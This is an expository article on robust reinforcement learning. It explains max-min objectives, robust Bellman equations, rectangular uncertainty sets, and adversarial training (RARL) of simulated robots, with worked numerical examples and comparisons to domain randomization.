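# How agents behave after training against an adversary in robust reinforcement learning

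## The basic setup of training against an adversary

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to produce agents that keep working when conditions differ from those they trained in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. Robust reinforcement learning adds an adversary, a second decision-maker that gains whatever the agent loses. The adversary may be another learning program or just a minimization in an equation. An agent that does well against it should also cope with milder trouble, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. How the agent manages to do well is often less obvious.

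### States, actions and returns

Suppose a cyclist can ride to work each morning over a footbridge or along the main road. The bridge takes 10 minutes, but it may be icy, and a fall adds 40 minutes. The road takes 15 minutes and never freezes.

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment: at home, on the bridge, on the road, at work. An action is one of the choices open to it there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action. After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number, which for the cyclist is minus the minutes spent. The return is the total reward over the whole run. Usually later rewards count for less, and the return is then

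r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after the current step. The cyclist's trip is short, so γ can be 1 here.

These pieces and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action make up a Markov decision process. Researchers call these probabilities the dynamics of the environment. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action. If the chance of a fall on the bridge is 5%, the expected return is −(10 + 0.05 × 40) = −12 for the bridge and −15 for the road, so the best policy is to take the bridge.

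### The worst case as an opponent

The 5% chance of a fall was a guess in the nominal model, the environment as the designer specified it. Suppose the cyclist knows only that the chance is between 0 and 20%. That range defines an uncertainty set, a set of models any of which might be true. At 20%, the bridge has an expected return of −18, which is worse than the road's. A cyclist who judges each route by its worst case therefore takes the road, and loses an average of three minutes each morning if the true chance is 5%.

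In general, write J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when the dynamics are P, and U for the uncertainty set. The max-min objective is

maximize over π the minimum over P in U of J(π, P).

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and the agent looks for the policy that maximizes it. A Markov decision process with this objective is called a robust Markov decision process. Planners solve it state by state with a modified recursion called the robust Bellman equation.

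A second player can also do the minimizing, such as a spiteful neighbor who decides each night how much water to pour on the bridge. Each player now has its own set of actions, and the next state depends on both players' choices. The cyclist tries to raise a single shared reward while the neighbor tries to lower it. This is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into reinforcement learning because the older theory could treat other agents only as fixed parts of the environment. In a game, how good a policy is depends on the opponent. The max-min criterion rates each policy against the opponent that makes it look worst, and Littman remarked that this favors conservative strategies over daring ones.

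Training against an adversary can also favor randomness. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it, while choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees an average payoff of zero. If both players may randomize, the max-min and min-max values of a zero-sum game are equal, and the solution is an equilibrium in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy.

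Littman tested the idea on a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. Some players learned with a max-min rule and others with ordinary Q-learning, which does not account for an opponent. One of the Q-learning policies won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent, the best result of the four policies tested. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The policy that had won 76.3% won no games against its challenger, while the two max-min policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. A perfect player would win 50%, and the max-min policies probably fell short because training had stopped too soon. A policy can evidently do well against one opponent and win no games against another, and training a new adversary against a frozen agent remains a common way to look for that worst case.

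### Why designers add an adversary

Designers add an adversary to the training of robots and controllers because simulators have errors, even though most of these systems face no real opponent. Practice on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so agents often learn in simulation, but simulated motors, contacts and delays never quite match the real ones. Researchers call this mismatch the reality gap or the simulation-to-reality gap, and it can make a policy tuned to the simulator fail on the hardware.

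The idea of treating a model's errors as an opponent comes from control engineering. When a model is wrong, the real machine drifts from the state the model predicted, and an engineer can describe the drift as if the model were right and something had pushed the machine. For instance, unexpectedly high friction under a robot's foot amounts to an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion. These forces depend on what the machine is doing and may repeatedly push it in the same direction, so a controller that copes with independent random jolts may still fail.

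H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, deals with this by preparing for the most damaging disturbance. Let w be the disturbance and z the error that it causes. The engineer designs a controller that keeps the largest possible ratio of the size of z to the size of w below some number g. A result known as the small gain theorem then guarantees that the system stays stable under any modeling error that is itself stable and turns z back into a disturbance with a gain smaller than 1/g. The same problem can be written as a game over the quantity

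∫ (z² − g²w²) dt,

which the controller tries to make small and the disturbance tries to make large. The term g²w² acts as a price on force: a disturbance gains from pushing only where the push causes enough error to pay for itself.

Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this game to learning agents, and published a journal version in 2005. Their method trains an "actor" that controls the system and a "disturber" that pushes it, and adds to the agent's reward a term that grows with the size of the disturbance withstood. If this term has too little weight, the game has no solution. In a linear test problem, the learned policies came close to the analytical solutions from H-infinity theory. A more informative test was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Both a standard agent and a robust one learned the task with a 1-kilogram pendulum and a friction coefficient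 of 0.01. With 3 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.3, the robust agent still succeeded but the standard one failed. Under the training conditions, however, the standard agent got the pendulum up in fewer swings.

Deep learning made larger problems practical. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues used neural networks for both players and let the adversary apply forces to simulated walking and hopping robots. They argued that nobody can list every way a simulator might be wrong, and that an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures will search for the ones that matter. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, its designer can also give it powers the agent lacks, such as changing the floor's friction mid-stride. Much of the later work with learned adversaries builds on this method, known as RARL.

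### What an adversary may alter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, divides each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into stages. The environment produces a state, the agent observes it and picks an action, and the environment responds. An adversary can interfere at any of these stages.

An adversary that acts on the observations gives the agent a false reading, usually within a small distance of the truth. The agent chooses its action from that reading, while the adversary leaves the true state unchanged. If the adversary acts on the actions instead, the machine does something other than what the agent chose. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in a survey also titled *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe two versions of this by Tessler and colleagues. In one, the machine executes a weighted average of the two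 actions, with weight η on the adversary's, which resembles a constant unwanted load on a robot arm. In the other, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability η at each step, which resembles a sudden shove.

An adversary that acts on the dynamics changes how the environment responds. It may pick physical parameters or transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, or apply outside forces as in RARL. An adversary may also be another player with its own body and moves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, cite Gleave and colleagues as an example, who trained an opponent against a fixed agent. That opponent cannot tamper with the agent's sensors and affects the agent's observations only through its own behavior. Gu and colleagues include a door-opening task in which a second robot arm gets in the way of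 the first.

Changes to the agent's actions, its observations and the dynamics can overlap. Weakening every motor command has much the same effect as raising friction, and a distorted observation can look to the agent like a change in the dynamics. Changes in the dynamics matter most for the behaviors discussed here, because the harm they can do often depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. Ice on a bridge, for example, doesn't affect a cyclist on the road. The agent can therefore defend itself by choosing which states to enter as well as by acting skillfully in each one.

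There is also a practical reason. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, combined several kinds of disruption in a hopping task and a pushing task. Of these, changed dynamics reduced the agents' performance most in both tasks.

### Domain randomization as the usual comparison

Domain randomization is a simpler alternative to training against an adversary. The simulator draws new settings at random, typically at the start of each training run, and the agent learns to do well on average across the draws. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. Their object detector, trained on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, located real objects to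 within about 1.5 centimeters. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the method to masses, friction, damping and delays, and a real robot then pushed objects with no further training.

The objective is the same as max-min except that it takes an average over models instead of the minimum. In the cyclist example, if every fall probability between 0 and 20% is equally likely, the bridge has an average return of −14 and beats the road, so the randomized cyclist takes it. The max-min cyclist considered the same range of conditions but takes the road. EPOpt, one of the methods between these two, trains on the worst fraction of the sampled models. A cyclist who averages over only the worst tenth of the range gets −17.6 for the bridge and takes the road.

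In their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) treat both EPOpt and RARL as domain randomization aimed at the lower tail of outcomes instead of the mean. They judge that the added caution is worthwhile when the target conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, and that it otherwise wastes performance. That seems broadly right. Changes in real friction aren't timed to hurt the agent, so an agent trained against an adversary will often prepare for worse conditions than it meets. Random sampling also has a weakness, since the agent learns little from many of the samples. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that sampling parameters uniformly can produce policies that are both suboptimal and erratic.

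Domain randomization is a strong baseline. In tests on the hopping robot, Chen and colleagues found that a version of it did best under changed dynamics among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, ahead of RARL. That version used a different underlying learning algorithm from the library's two versions of RARL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for average rather than worst-case performance.

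### The standard simulated tasks

Most experiments with learned adversaries use a few small robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots all move in two dimensions. The table gives the versions that Pinto and colleagues used.

| Task | Body | Numbers in the state | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A pole balanced on a sliding cart | 4 | Center of the pole |
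| Hopper | One leg with a foot, 3 powered joints | 11 | The foot |
| Walker2D | Two legs and a torso, 6 powered joints | 17 | Both feet |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs and a long torso, 6 powered joints | 17 | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid, 2 powered joints | 8 | Center of the body |

The states consist of positions or angles and their velocities. In the pendulum task, the agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, up to 1,000. In the other four tasks, it earns reward mainly for moving forward, and in Hopper and Walker2D a fall ends the run. To test a trained agent, researchers usually change a mass or a friction coefficient, or train a new adversary against it, and record the return.

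The tasks are old but still in use. Chen and colleagues included Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah in their October 2026 benchmark, changing gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10% to 40%. They scaled each task's results so that two fixed reference scores became 0 and 100. Across all their tasks, which also covered driving, navigation and manipulation, robust methods as a group beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 points under the most severe.

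Numbers like these show that an agent held up, but not how. The tasks also give it few ways to do so. The adversary can apply force to Hopper wherever it goes, and Hopper can't use its three joints to affect the source of that force, so it can only change how it moves. The cyclist can only learn to ride over the ice or take the other route. With a bag of salt, the cyclist could also melt the ice, and with a key to the shed where the neighbor keeps the hose, the cyclist could take the hose away. Which defenses can an agent learn, given what its environment lets it do?

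## How a worst-case planner chooses in a robust Markov decision process

If the designer specifies the uncertainty set in advance, a planner can compute a robust policy without training against an adversary. It does this by solving the robust Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state as the largest return the planner can guarantee from there, whichever model in the set is true. Small cases are easy to solve by hand, and they show that a planner's caution depends more on the shape of the uncertainty set than on its size.

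### One backup, step by step

Let v(s) be the value of state s, and let U(s, a) be the set of probability distributions over next states that might hold when the agent takes action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credit this approach to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and a more general version to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013. Researchers often call the adversary in this equation "nature".

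A backup applies the right-hand side once to a guess at the values. For each action, the planner finds the permitted distribution that gives the action its lowest value. It then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value and records that value as the new value of the state. Each backup shrinks the largest error in the guess by at least the factor γ, so repeated backups converge on the true values.

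In an invented example, a delivery robot repeatedly crosses a yard by a short route or a long one. The short route gives a reward of 10, or −100 if the robot slips, and the next crossing begins as usual either way. The long route always gives a reward of 3. The slip probability is 0.05 in the nominal model, but the designer allows for any value from 0 to 0.10. The discount factor is 0.9.

The planner starts with a value estimate of zero. In the first backup, nature picks a slip probability of 0.10 for the short route, which gives a worst case of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The long route gives 3, so the new value is 3. In the second backup, the short route gives −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and the long route gives 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. The value rises from 3 to 5.7 to 8.13 and converges to 30, and the long route has the higher value in every backup.

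A planner that trusts the nominal model takes the short route instead. At a slip probability of 0.05, that route is worth 4.5 per crossing, or 45 over the discounted run. If the nominal model is right, the worst-case planner is clearly overcautious and gives up a third of its possible return. If the slip probability is really 0.10, the short route returns −10 over the run, much worse than the long route.

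For a slip probability p, the short route is worth 10 − 110p, which falls to 3 at p = 7/110, or about 0.064. A planner with an upper limit of 0.06 always takes the short route, and one with a limit of 0.07 never does. The lower limit and the nominal estimate don't affect the choice, even if the designer has excellent evidence that 0.05 is the most likely figure. Setting the upper limit therefore amounts to choosing the route, at least while the robot has no third option, such as giving up some reward to clear the hazard.

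### Why nature can choose afresh at every step

The backup minimizes separately for each state and action, which is valid only if nature's separate choices together form a single model in the uncertainty set. Rectangularity is the assumption that they always do. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choice for any other. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different states are still independent, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

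This assumption is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, among convex sets that include their own boundaries, only rectangular ones allow a planner to compute worst-case returns by backups for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting point. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adapts a proof of this in which the agent has no choices and earns reward in only one state, while nature sets the transitions along the links of a network. To keep the agent away from the rewarded state for as long as possible, nature must find a loop that visits every state exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient general solution.

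Rectangularity also affects what the planner can gain from experience. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0. The other model swaps these outcomes. Suppose nature must pick one model and keep it. The agent can toss a coin the first time, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.29. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees only 2.37.

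If nature instead chooses again on each visit, the agent learns nothing about the second outcome from the first, and the guarantee drops back to 2.37. The guarantee is also 2.37 if nature must choose once but may choose a blend of the two models, because under an even blend both actions lead to the good state half the time and the agent has nothing to learn. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved more generally that, over a convex rectangular set, a nature that chooses once does as much harm as one that can choose again at every step. The planner therefore loses nothing by using a policy that depends only on the present state.

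In the yard, a hundred crossings of the short route without a slip would not change the worst-case planner's choice, because its uncertainty set would still allow a slip probability of 0.10 on the next crossing. The planner also gathers no evidence about the short route, because it takes the long one. It will switch to the short route only if someone shrinks the uncertainty set.

### When the best choice is a coin toss

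Suppose the yard has two short routes, left and right, and nature has a limited amount of ice to divide between them, so their slip probabilities always add up to 0.10. If the planner commits to either short route, nature puts all the ice there and the worst case is −1. The best fixed choice is still the long route, at 3. But if the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between the short routes, its overall chance of slipping is 0.05 however nature divides the ice. This guarantees an expected value of 4.5, so the planner no longer uses the long route.

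This set is s-rectangular, because it ties together two actions in the same state. The Bellman equation for such sets lets the planner choose a probability π(a) for each action, and nature responds to the whole mixture:

v(s) = max over π of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a) Σ P(s′ | a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, both short routes could have a slip probability of 0.10 at once. Tossing a coin to choose between them would then not help, and the planner would go back to the long route. Grand-Clément relates (s,a)-rectangular problems to games in which the players take turns, and s-rectangular ones to games in which they move at the same time, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the s-rectangular case, nature must choose the slip probabilities before the coin lands.

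The best mixture can be uneven. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, which has two states and two actions, the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Such policies can be awkward to use because a doctor, for instance, may find it hard to justify a treatment that a random number generator picked, even if the randomness provides the guarantee.

### Where the pull toward safe states comes from

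Many worst-case planners avoid states from which something could go badly wrong. A simple uncertainty set shows why. Suppose that the nominal model holds except that nature may move a share ε of the probability to any outcome that the action can produce. The expected value is linear in where that share goes, so nature sends all of it to the worst outcome. The backup for an action becomes

(1 − ε) × expected value + ε × minimum value,

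where the value of an outcome includes both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Compared with the nominal backup, the action loses ε × (expected value − minimum value).

The loss depends on how far the worst outcome lies below the average, not on how likely the designer thought that outcome was. The long route in the yard has only one outcome, so it loses nothing. The short route has a nominal value of 4.5 and a minimum of −100, leaving aside the future, which is the same for both routes, so it loses 104.5ε. When two percent of the probability moves to the worst outcome (ε = 0.02), the short route is worth 2.41 and the planner switches to the long route.

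With more states, the loss spreads backward. A state from which the agent might reach a disaster has a low value, so the next backup lowers the value of actions that might lead to that state, and later backups do the same for earlier states. The planner may therefore change course several steps before the danger.

The result depends on where nature may send the probability. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version, the contamination model, in which nature may send the share ε to any state. The minimum state value is then the same for every action, so it cancels when the planner compares actions. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the planner faces an ordinary planning problem with the discount factor (1 − ε)γ in place of γ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it chooses the same actions as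 a non-robust planner with a discount factor of 0.81. The lower discount factor gives later rewards less weight, so the planner may even take fewer precautions against distant dangers.

This model differs from tampering with the agent's actions in a way that affects behavior, although Kumar and colleagues call the two equivalent. An adversary that replaces the agent's action with probability η can send the agent only where some available action leads. It can do the same harm whatever the agent intended, so it doesn't change which action is best once the values of the next states are known. But it lowers the value of any state where one wrong move would be disastrous, such as the edge of a cliff. A planner facing this adversary therefore keeps away from such states, whereas a planner facing the unrestricted version has no particular reason to.

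### Robustness as a penalty

The loss that nature causes can often be written as a penalty, with no adversary in the formula. Adding a penalty to an objective to favor certain solutions is called regularization. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor showed that regularized decision processes are robust ones in which only the reward is uncertain. When the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty also depends on the values of the states. A later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), notes that statisticians had long known of a similar link in regression and classification, which can be treated as single-step decision problems.

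Kumar and colleagues give the penalty for sets that contain every model within a certain distance of the nominal one. The easiest case to check is an (s,a)-rectangular set in which nature may change the next-state probabilities by a total of β, counting increases and decreases alike. The most harmful change takes β/2 from the state with the highest value and gives it to the state with the lowest. The robust backup is therefore the nominal backup minus

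γβ × (highest value − lowest value) / 2.

This saves a lot of computation because the planner no longer has to search for the worst model. Such formulas have sped up existing robust versions of policy gradient, a standard learning method, by two orders of magnitude.

The formula takes the highest and lowest values over all states, so the penalty depends on what the agent does only if β does. If β is the same everywhere, every action in every state loses the same amount, and the best policy is still the nominal one, though with a lower guarantee. To get caution from this kind of set, the designer has to assign a larger β to actions whose effects are less well known. The formula also ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such sets may contain absurd models and make policies needlessly conservative.

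For s-rectangular sets, the penalty is multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the policy is. If nature's changes are measured by Euclidean distance, the multiplier is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action, about 0.71 for an even choice between two actions, and 0.5 for an even choice among four. Spreading the choices reduces the penalty, so a worst-case planner can do better by randomizing.

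An agent trained with the right penalty and no opponent can therefore behave exactly like one that plans against nature. An observer can't tell from an agent's hesitancy or randomness which method produced it.

### Linking the dangers together

Rectangular sets let nature choose the worst transition probabilities in every state at once, but errors in a model often have common causes. A patient's genes, for example, may affect how the disease progresses at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent such links with a factor model. Each factor is a probability distribution over next states, and the transition probabilities for every state and action are a fixed mixture of a few shared factors. Nature chooses the factors, so changing one affects every state whose mixture includes it. If nature can choose each factor independently of the others,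 the planner can solve the problem efficiently, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

This approach was compared with an s-rectangular one on two small problems. In the first, a machine wears out over eight stages and the planner decides when to repair it. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who may be in any of five states of health or may die. The table gives the results when each probability could be wrong by up to 0.09. Scores are scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. The last column is an average over 10,000 models with independent random errors.

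| Problem | Robust policy | Nominal model | Worst case in its own set | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | Factor model | 100.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| Machine repair | s-rectangular | 97.8 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Drug dose | Factor model | 92.9 | 36.6 | 73.8 |
| Drug dose | s-rectangular | 89.6 | 38.7 | 64.9 |

In the machine problem, planning for the worst case under the factor model led to the same policy as the nominal model. The s-rectangular policy scored 2.2 points lower in the nominal model and raised its own worst case only from 85.5 to 86.6. It was also randomized in every run.

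Small errors did far more damage in the drug problem. The nominal policy's score fell from 100 to 35.6 in the factor model's worst case and to 31.5 in the s-rectangular set's. The factor policy gave up 7.1 points in the nominal model to raise its worst case by 0.9, while the s-rectangular policy gave up 10.4 to gain 7.2. The s-rectangular policy therefore gained more in the worst case per point lost in the nominal model. But the factor policy scored about 9 points higher on random models, and Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded that factor models are less conservative. They reported scores but not doses, so the results don't show what behavior lowered the return.

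Grand-Clément and colleagues later undermined that conclusion by proving that, if rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor model of this kind gives the same worst-case returns as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. This is because the worst choice for a factor is the one that makes low-value states more likely, and that choice is the same wherever the factor appears. If one cold front ices both short routes in the yard, linking the routes doesn't restrict nature, because ice on both is already the worst case. The advantage in the table must therefore come from something other than the links, such as the different amounts of error that the two sets allowed.

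A link between uncertain quantities makes the planner less cautious only when nature must do less harm in one place to do more in another. The two short routes that share a fixed amount of ice are an example within a single state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, where a high value of a shared parameter hurts the agent in one state and a low value hurts it in the other. If the agent may start in either state, nature can't choose the worst value for both. Uncertainty sets like these can be less conservative, but backups can't solve the resulting problems in general.

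### Limiting how often nature may deviate

One way around this is to let nature depart from the nominal model at most D times, as in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012). With D = 0 the planner trusts the nominal model, and with D equal to the number of steps it faces the usual rectangular worst case.

The problem's difficulty depends on what the planner can see. If nature fixes the affected states in advance and the planner can't observe the deviations, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when the set for each state is just a line segment between two points. If both sides can respond to events and the planner learns of each deviation after it happens, the planner can use backups again by including the number of deviations nature has left in the state. Examples of visible deviations include a storm on a helicopter's route and a stock market crash.

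In the yard with one short route, suppose the slip probability is 0.05, but nature may raise it to 0.10 on a single crossing, after which the planner finds out. Ignore discounting. Raising the probability lowers the robot's expected return by 5.5 if it is on the short route and has no effect if it is on the long one. Each crossing by the long route returns 1.5 less than a normal crossing by the short route. While nature hasn't yet acted, the planner takes the short route if four or more crossings remain, because avoiding it on all of them would lose at least 6, which is more than 5.5. If three or fewer remain, it takes the long route. Once nature has acted, the planner always takes the short route. The planner that assumed a slip probability of 0.10 on every crossing never took the short route.

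Mannor and colleagues also show how to choose D when deviations are random and independent. If each of 100 steps has a 5% chance of deviating, their formula gives at least a 95% chance that no more than 11 will, whereas a planner using a rectangular set prepares for all 100 to deviate.

They tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items and usually gets about 10 customers a day, but on random days 20 arrive at once, and it pays a penalty for each customer it can't serve. When D was close to the expected number of such days, the policy did about as well as the best policy for someone who knew the true probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes and planning for one every day both did worse. The test favored the method because the rushes were random, as the method assumes, and they knew roughly how many to expect. A designer without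 that knowledge has to guess D, and the choice affects the planner's caution much as the upper limit on the slip probability did in the yard.

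## How a learned adversary is trained and what both sides learn

A planner for a robust Markov decision process needs an uncertainty set before it can look for the worst case. That set is hard to specify for a walking robot, because the simulator may be wrong in many small ways. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second neural network finds harmful conditions by trial and error while the agent learns to cope with them.

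### The training loop

At every step, both players see the same state and act at the same time. The agent sends commands to its motors, the adversary applies forces to the agent's body, and the simulator works out the next state from both. If the agent earns a reward of r, the adversary earns −r. Pinto and colleagues start both networks with random settings and then alternate between two phases:

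1. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both players acting, and update the agent to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the agent. Run the simulator again, and update the adversary to lower the agent's return.

A frozen opponent is in effect part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. They avoided computing an exact solution to the game because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of available actions.

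The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise specialize in resisting one fixed pattern of pushes. But if the two take turns updating, training may never settle. In rock, paper, scissors, two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other cycle through the same moves forever. Training can also stall if the adversary becomes too strong for the agent. This happened in a walking task in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the agent often slumped and barely moved.

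The adversary's reward determines what kind of harm it learns to cause. In the pendulum task, the agent loses 800 of its possible 1,000 points if the adversary topples the pole at step 200, but none if the adversary only makes the pole wobble. Unlike the disturbance in H-infinity control, the adversary is not penalized for pushing hard, so its force needs a cap.

### The force limit and the worst percentiles

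At each step, the adversary chooses two numbers for the pendulum and Hopper, three for Swimmer, four for Walker2D and six for HalfCheetah. These numbers give the size and direction of the forces, up to a maximum that the designer sets by hand and keeps fixed throughout training.

Pinto and colleagues connect this maximum to a measure of risk called conditional value at risk. Suppose that the true model is drawn at random from some distribution. A policy π then has a return J that varies with the draw. Let Q_α be the return that J falls below with probability α. The agent's objective is to maximize

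E[J | J ≤ Q_α],

its average return over the worst fraction α of models. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. The cyclist who averaged over the worst tenth of fall probabilities was using this objective with α = 0.1.

EPOpt finds low returns by sampling models, while RARL uses an adversary to produce them. The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α. If the adversary has no force, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. More force makes the agent train on lower percentiles of return, but with too much force the agent can never succeed and has little to learn from.

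This is an argument by analogy. Pinto and colleagues don't prove that any force limit matches a particular α, and there is reason to doubt an exact match. The average over the worst fraction α equals the worst average an opponent could cause by changing the models' probabilities, if it can multiply each one by at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, that opponent can make a bad model at most ten times as likely, so it can do little with very improbable models. RARL's adversary is not limited by how probable its forces are. It can push at full strength in the most damaging direction at every step, even if no real error in mass or friction would produce that sequence of forces.

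Designers choose the limit by trying different values. Pinto's published example code sets it to 6 for the pendulum, without explanation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), which tests a later version of RARL in other simulated tasks, lists limits from 0.005 for a pendulum to 10 for a running four-legged robot. The limits are lower in sensitive tasks because larger forces made the agent's policy collapse.

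### Fifty policies per task

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone in each of the five tasks, each from a different random seed. Every policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training lasted 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the other tasks. The table shows the returns of the best policy from each group with no adversary and no change to the environment.

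| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +6.9% |
| Walker2D | 5418 | 5854 | +8.0% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −0.7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |

Training against an adversary did not generally lower returns, and the two largest differences favor RARL. This counts against the expectation that such training makes an agent overcautious. The averages over all 50 policies favor RARL even more clearly, with higher returns in every task except the pendulum, where the two methods were about equal. In Hopper, returns also varied much less between seeds. Since the best Hopper and Swimmer policies came from TRPO alone, RARL's higher averages in those tasks must have come from producing fewer poor policies.

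The gains can't come from robustness itself, though, because a robust policy's return in the nominal model can at most equal that of the best policy for that model. If RARL scored higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, TRPO alone had not found the best policy. The adversary evidently helped the agent learn, perhaps by pushing it away from poor policies early in training. That benefit may have hidden a reduction in nominal return from robustness, which would show up against a better-trained baseline.

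Pinto and colleagues also tested the agents under new conditions. They first froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL agents did better, as expected, since they had practiced against similar opponents. The tests that changed mass and friction were more informative, because the adversary had never altered either. The Hopper and Walker2D agents, for example, had trained with a torso mass of 3.53 and were tested with lighter and heavier torsos. Returns fell less for the RARL agents than for the others as mass or friction moved away from its training value. When both changed together, the RARL agents earned higher returns for most combinations in Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two tasks tested this way.

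These results support the method's premise that training against forces prepares an agent for other kinds of error. They don't show what the agents did differently, because every test measured only the return.

### What the adversary learned to do

Pinto and colleagues looked at the adversary's behavior in two tasks. In the pendulum task, when the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further the same way. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel.

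The second push is cleverer because the adversary has learned to choose the direction that is hardest for the agent to correct. To catch a pole that is falling forward, the cart has to speed up, and a cart that is already moving fast may run out of track. If the adversary pushed backward instead, the agent could save the pole just by braking.

On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity to reduce friction. A foot's grip is proportional to how hard it presses on the ground, so a foot that presses half as hard slips at half the sideways force, as it would on a floor with half the friction. Training against this force may be part of why the agents coped better when the friction itself changed.

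There is no matching description of what the agents learned. The pendulum agent may have learned to keep its cart slow, since a slow cart gives the adversary less to exploit, or it may have learned to correct the pole faster at any speed. The returns don't distinguish these possibilities, but a plot of the cart's speed with and without adversarial training would have.

In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (2020), a simulated four-legged robot called Laikago learned to chase other robots that were learning to escape. Some of the escaping robots ran at full speed or in circles. Others waited for the chaser and then dodged sideways so that it overshot. The chaser learned a bounding gait, and for sharp turns it kept one front foot on the ground longer than usual and pivoted around it. The purpose of the pivot is easy to see because the adversary is a visible body and the task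 is to catch it. A change in Hopper's gait would be harder to interpret because Hopper's adversary is an invisible force.

### An adversary at the agent's own controls

RARL's adversary acts on the agent's body, so the designer needs a simulator they can modify. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions, so the designer has to choose only one number, η. In the takeover version, η is the probability that the adversary's action replaces the agent's. In the blended version, the two actions are combined in a weighted average, and η is the weight on the adversary's action.

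The two versions call for different kinds of policy. Let q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. With takeovers, the value of a state is

v(s) = (1 − η) × max over a of q(s, a) + η × min over b of q(s, b).

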